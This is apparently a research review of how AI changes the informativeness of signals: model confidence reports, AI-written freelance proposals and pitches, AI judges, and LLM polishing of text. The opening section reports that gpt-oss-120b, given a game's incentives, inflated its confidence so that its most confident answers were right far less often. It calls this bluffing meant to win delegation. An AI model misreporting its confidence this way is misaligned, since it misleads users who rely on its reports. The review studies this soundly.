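A system's confidence reports are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these reports are strategic signals in the sense that they shape how users come to rely on the system. Their framework holds the system's reporting rule fixed and studies whether the user accepts a recommendation or checks it. Arghal and colleagues report that in their pilot study of 180 people, feedback on each item and a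 scoring rule for users roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. Such feedback teaches people what a report means, but what they learn holds only while the reporting rule stays the same.

Changing the instructions can be enough to change the rule. Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice questions in mathematics, once with a plain request for its answer and confidence, and once with the instructions from their game:

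| | Plain request | Game instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or higher | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Someone who had tested the model with plain requests would expect about 87% of its most confident answers to be right. Under the game's instructions, only 74% were right, even though the model and the kind of question were the same.

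Past data therefore justify taking a confidence report at face value only if past reports were accurate and the same version of the system now faces similar tasks under the same instructions and rewards. If the system was overconfident by a steady amount, the user can correct for that instead. When the company that runs the system adds its own instructions, testing the model separately isn't enough, and the user needs results from the product as she will use it. If the company also trains the system on which reports lead customers to delegate, the system resembles Calvano and colleagues' learner, and even results from the finished product will go out of date.

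A long record of recent results protects the user more than the two-round game suggests. Out of 100 tasks with high reports, an honest system would succeed on about 85, and one that bluffed as often as gpt-oss-120b would succeed on about 60 if half its tasks were easy. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the user would learn what "high" currently means.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful reports. A system that succeeds on half of its tasks, the easy ones, is perfectly calibrated if it reports 50% confidence every time. Its reports are a form of babbling, since they don't help the user decide which tasks to delegate. She should also check whether the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

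Her decisions can also leave a gap in the record. If she delegates only after high reports, she never learns how the tasks with low reports would have turned out if delegated, so she can't tell whether the system is hiding easy ones. She could delegate a random sample of them to find out. In Arghal and colleagues' example, a hard task is worth 0.05 to her on average if she delegates it and 0.50 if she does it herself. Delegating one in 20 of the tasks with low reports would therefore reduce her average payoff by at most about 0.02 per low report.

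## Applications written or judged by AI

Job applicants now use language models to write their applications, and some employers use them to judge applications. Either practice can change what an application reveals about the applicant. Two studies measured such a change using records of an online job market from before and after AI writing tools arrived. Three experiments examined parts of the process separately.

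### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Employers on Freelancer.com post short jobs, such as building a web page, and freelancers from around the world bid for them. A bid contains a price and a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter. In April 2023 the site launched the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a proposal for a particular job with one click. Only freelancers on certain paid plans had access to it, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

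Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They argue that a tailored proposal used to work as the kind of signal Michael Spence described in 1973, which is informative because able people need less effort to produce it. Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a proposal.

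Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the freelancer had understood the task's goal. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18, giving double weight to the five questions about tailoring. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. In a small check, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

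They then compared jobs posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with jobs posted after late March 2024:

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that helps a bid as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for three extra points | 4.7 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

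The third row shows how employers responded to a tailored proposal. The last row is closer to showing what the proposal meant, because it relates the proposal to how well the job turned out. After March 2024, that relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

The last row covers only freelancers whom employers hired, 8,185 before ChatGPT and 1,659 after March 2024. Someone who wins a job with a poor proposal probably has some other strength, which makes proposals look less informative than they are. But this distortion should be greatest when employers rely heavily on proposals, as they did before ChatGPT, so it's unlikely to explain the fall.

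Scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but a high score was no longer evidence that the freelancer had made an effort. Before ChatGPT, the proposals a freelancer spent longer on usually scored higher than her other ones. Proposals from the AI Bid Writer scored 11.88 on average, and those that took longer tended to score lower.

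### How employers reacted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids from the eight months around the tool's launch, on about 114,000 jobs in internet marketing and PHP, a programming language for websites. They measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in vocabulary between a proposal and the job post, with more weight on unusual words. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and ignores style and word order. Before the launch, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another had about a 17% better chance of winning the job.

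Cui and colleagues compared how proposals changed over time among 3,853 freelancers with access to the tool and 14,395 without it. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Many freelancers with access rarely used the tool, and the estimated effect of using it was 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers who had previously written the least tailored proposals gained the most.

The language model GPT-4 came out a month before the launch, so the researchers had to assume that its effects on the two groups had settled by then. Their result for tailoring remains under moderate departures from this assumption. They also found that access made a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, 5.2% more likely, but that result does not remain under such departures.

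The study's best-known figure comes from a different comparison of the whole market before and after the launch. Before the launch, a proposal that scored 0.1 higher for tailoring was 0.37 percentage points more likely to get a callback. Afterwards, that advantage fell by 52%, to 0.18 points, and the relationship between tailoring and job offers disappeared. This comparison has no control group, because every employer faced the same changed market, so other AI tools may account for some of the fall. But the fall began in the first month after the launch and lasted for the rest of the period.

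Cui and colleagues found that employers had come to value tailoring less at every level of tailoring. They checked this because AI might instead have pushed most proposals up to a level where employers had never cared about further tailoring.

The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have come from ChatGPT, but the figures suggest that freelancers who wrote their own proposals also benefited less from tailoring, because employers who can't tell the two kinds apart have to give tailoring less weight in both.

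Employers who had hired on the site before the launch discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for other employers. Few employers hire often enough there to learn from the results of their choices. Cui and colleagues suggest that the experienced employers noticed the change because they knew what proposals used to look like.

The 52% fall measures how employers read proposals, which could differ from what the proposals revealed. Receivers in laboratory games often trust messages too much, and these employers could have trusted proposals too little. But Galdin and Silbert's data on finished jobs suggest they were right to become more sceptical.

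Employers turned instead to freelancers' work histories. Callbacks became 22% more strongly linked to the site's reputation score, which summarizes past jobs and reviews, but the link between that score and final offers did not change noticeably. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, in the share of jobs filled, or in the share completed. These totals don't measure whether employers still picked the best person available. Newcomers also have less chance to make up for a missing work history with a good letter.

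### A simulated market without letters

Neither study observed freelancers' ability directly. Galdin and Silbert estimated how the loss of informative proposals would affect who gets work by building a structural model, a set of equations for how freelancers choose their prices and effort and how employers choose among them. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT. They inferred that effort was easier for a freelancer if she put more of it into a proposal than others in her position did, and they counted that as higher ability.

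They then simulated the same market with no informative proposals, so employers had to rely on prices and visible facts such as reputation and country. In this simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower pay made up for lower ability.

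Two estimates explain most of this result. Visible facts accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so without the proposals employers had little else to judge freelancers by. More capable freelancers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when competition shifted to price.

The figures of 19% and 14% therefore describe a hypothetical extreme, whereas employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring. The simulation also leaves out any effect of AI on how well freelancers do the work itself. This may be why Cui and colleagues found no fall in pay, although their data end five months after the launch.

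The studies disagree about how well work histories can replace letters. If visible facts explain only 3% of ability, the employers who turned to reputation scores gained little from them, and matches could have become worse even though the number of completed jobs held steady. But ability in the model means only what effort on proposals can reveal, and a work history may show other things, such as whether someone delivers on time.

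The two studies measured tailoring differently, and both found that employers came to value it less. But they examined the same website and the same tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied separate markets.

### Telling experts from non-experts

Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided the problem of unobserved ability by recruiting people whose backgrounds they knew. In 2023, 343 people wrote pitches either for jobs in data science and management consulting or for start-ups in retail and education. Each person had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote pitches for both, trying to appear expert in each. They first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to revise.

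Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, each judged eight of these pitches. They knew which ones had involved ChatGPT. For each pitch they estimated the probability that the writer was an expert, choosing from five ranges between 0 and 100%. Half of the pitches came from experts.

Cowgill and colleagues report that access to ChatGPT lowered the accuracy of screening by 4 to 9%. The 9% figure is a rise in the logarithm of the squared error, and the 4% figure is a rise in the evaluators' uncertainty. The squared error itself rose only from about 0.304 to 0.307, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

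With ChatGPT, the share of judgements in the range closest to the truth fell from 22% to 19%, and the share in the range furthest from it fell from 17% to 16%. These measures differ because the logarithm gives most weight to the loss of very accurate judgements. ChatGPT made evaluators less decisive, and whether that is a real loss depends on how much harm the largest mistakes do.

The evaluators were not good at this task to begin with, so their judgements contained little information for ChatGPT to remove. Across all pitches, the writer was an expert 54% of the time when they put the probability above 80%, and 44% of the time when they put it below 20%. Their squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" every time.

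Readers rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, but their average estimate of the chance that the writer was an expert stayed at 45%. They also said they would pay about $39 for a background check or market research after reading a ChatGPT pitch, compared with $37 otherwise.

### Why AI can also make a pitch more informative

In Cowgill and colleagues' model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's expertise, her effort, the boost she gets from AI and random noise. In equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so the evaluator can subtract it. Let E, G and N be the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and let C be the covariance between expertise and boost. C is positive if experts gain more from AI than non-experts do, and negative if they gain less. The share of the evaluator's uncertainty about expertise that remains after reading the pitch is

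1 − (E + C)² / [E × (E + G + 2C + N)]

Suppose that E and N are both 1. Without AI, G and C are zero and half of the uncertainty remains. If AI gives everyone the same boost, the evaluator can subtract it and nothing changes. But if the boost varies from person to person, with a variance of 1, the result depends on who gains:

| Who gains more from AI | C | Uncertainty remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | −0.5 | 88% |
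| Neither group | 0 | 67% |
| Experts | 0.5 | 44% |

With these numbers, AI makes pitches more informative once C exceeds about 0.37. Experts' pitches are then so much better than non-experts' that the evaluator can identify experts more easily than without AI.

Cowgill and colleagues estimated that C was slightly negative overall, negative for writers from English-speaking countries and positive for writers from other countries, such as Poland and Mexico. Their explanation is that an expert with limited English still knows the terms of her field and can guide and correct ChatGPT, while a non-expert with limited English can't. ChatGPT raised the evaluators' typical squared error by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered it by about 16% for the others.

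The evidence for this reversal is mixed. The evaluators' uncertainty did not clearly improve for writers from non-English-speaking countries. ChatGPT also raised the ratings of these writers' pitches less than those of other writers, the opposite of what the theoretical model predicts. The model shows how AI could improve screening, but one experiment with mixed results isn't enough reason to expect that it will.

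The estimates are also relevant to Qian and Yu's assumption that manipulation ability is unrelated to quality among people with the same credentials. On Freelancer.com, the freelancers with the least tailored proposals gained the most from the tool. In this experiment, the relationship differed in sign between groups of countries, so an employer would have to measure the relationship among its own applicants.

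### Writing for an AI judge

An employer can also change what it receives by changing who judges it. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 pictures each. They told about half of them that a graduate student would grade the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus. Afterwards, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, on a scale from 0 to 9:

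| | Writers expecting a human judge | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to evaluate them wrote more in less time. They also pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers took as a sign that they were using outside tools, including language models.

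The effect on quality is less clear. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the captions written for it, while the students gave them slightly higher grades. When Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the students graded captions written for a human higher, by 12 to 21% of a standard deviation. But people wrote longer captions because they expected an AI judge. The adjusted comparison shows that these captions were worse than captions of the same length written for a human, so an employer that cares about the captions as a whole may not be worse off.

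Almog and colleagues suggest that the adjusted quality was lower because praise from a person is more rewarding. Participants with a human judge said they would be happier about a high grade (4.41 out of 5) than those with ChatGPT did (4.09). The use of outside tools doesn't explain the lower quality, since pasted captions tended to get higher grades. Beliefs about which judge is more lenient don't explain it either, because people competed only with others who had the same judge.

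Because the experiment assigned judges to writers at random, it shows that the announcement itself changed the work. It doesn't show whether grades became a worse guide to skill, since nobody measured the writers' skill separately. The change in the work also reveals a problem with the common practice of testing an AI grader on work people did for human judges, since the grader will later receive different work. Firms have a strong incentive to switch to AI graders, as grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the students.

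### What polishing removes

If AI changes how people write, readers might learn to adjust for it, much as headquarters learned to subtract the manager's usual exaggeration. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested how far this is possible. They took about 34,000 short texts, mostly tweets, online comments and requests, that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility, politeness and irony. They had four small language models polish the texts, then measured how well automated readers could recover the original ratings.

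The loss depended on the model and the quality being measured. Llama-3.1-8B changed about 36% of the text in a message. Its polished versions kept nearly all the information about topic, irony and whether the message was positive or negative, but only 67% of the information about politeness and 42% about hostility. Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the text and kept at least 94% of the information about every quality. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the text but kept at least 89% of the information about every quality, so rewriting alone didn't cause the loss.

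In one example, an automated reader scored a mildly dismissive comment at 0.33 for hostility and an openly hostile one at 0.93. After Llama polished the comments, the scores fell to 0.04 and 0.01. Llama had removed swearing, one of the main clues to hostility, from 82% of the messages that contained it.

To see whether a reader could adapt, Chen and Chen trained new readers on polished messages. The new readers recovered 39% of the lost information about hostility and 54% about politeness. The rest seems to have been lost because polishing made very different messages almost the same. Telling a language model that the text had been polished recovered only 6% of the lost information about hostility.

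The study used no human readers, and a better reader might recover more. It also didn't test for signs of competence, so its percentages don't apply directly to cover letters. An employer who judges applicants partly by tone has more reason to worry about polishing than one who looks only for the facts in a letter.

### From AI-written text to AI-produced scores

People made the judgements in the studies of Freelancer.com and of expert pitches, but some of the findings must also hold for software. If two applicants' letters no longer differ in any way related to ability, a program that reads only the letters can't tell which applicant is more able either. But if some differences remain, people may overlook them. Cowgill and colleagues' evaluators were poor judges even without ChatGPT, so we can't infer much from their errors about how well a good program would do.

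Galdin and Silbert's work gives more direct evidence, because their measure of tailoring is a score produced by AI. The same model graded proposals from before and after ChatGPT on the same nine questions, but a higher score predicted a better result only before ChatGPT. Freelancers weren't trying to raise this score, since the researchers computed it later. If employers had used it to choose whom to hire, freelancers would also have had a reason to try to raise it.

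In Cui and colleagues' study, employers began to discount tailored letters within a month, without anyone telling them to. But a program with fixed weights would have kept rewarding those letters until someone changed it.

AI judges can also have preferences unrelated to the applicant. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), the researchers gave every writing model the same instructions for turning a CV and a job description into a cover letter. They told the models to leave out anything they were unsure of, and had every letter signed "Alexis" to hide the applicant's gender. The AI evaluators favoured letters from certain models, whatever the quality of the candidate. A high score may therefore depend partly on which writing tool an applicant used. An employer could check for this by having several models write letters from the same CV and comparing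 the scores.
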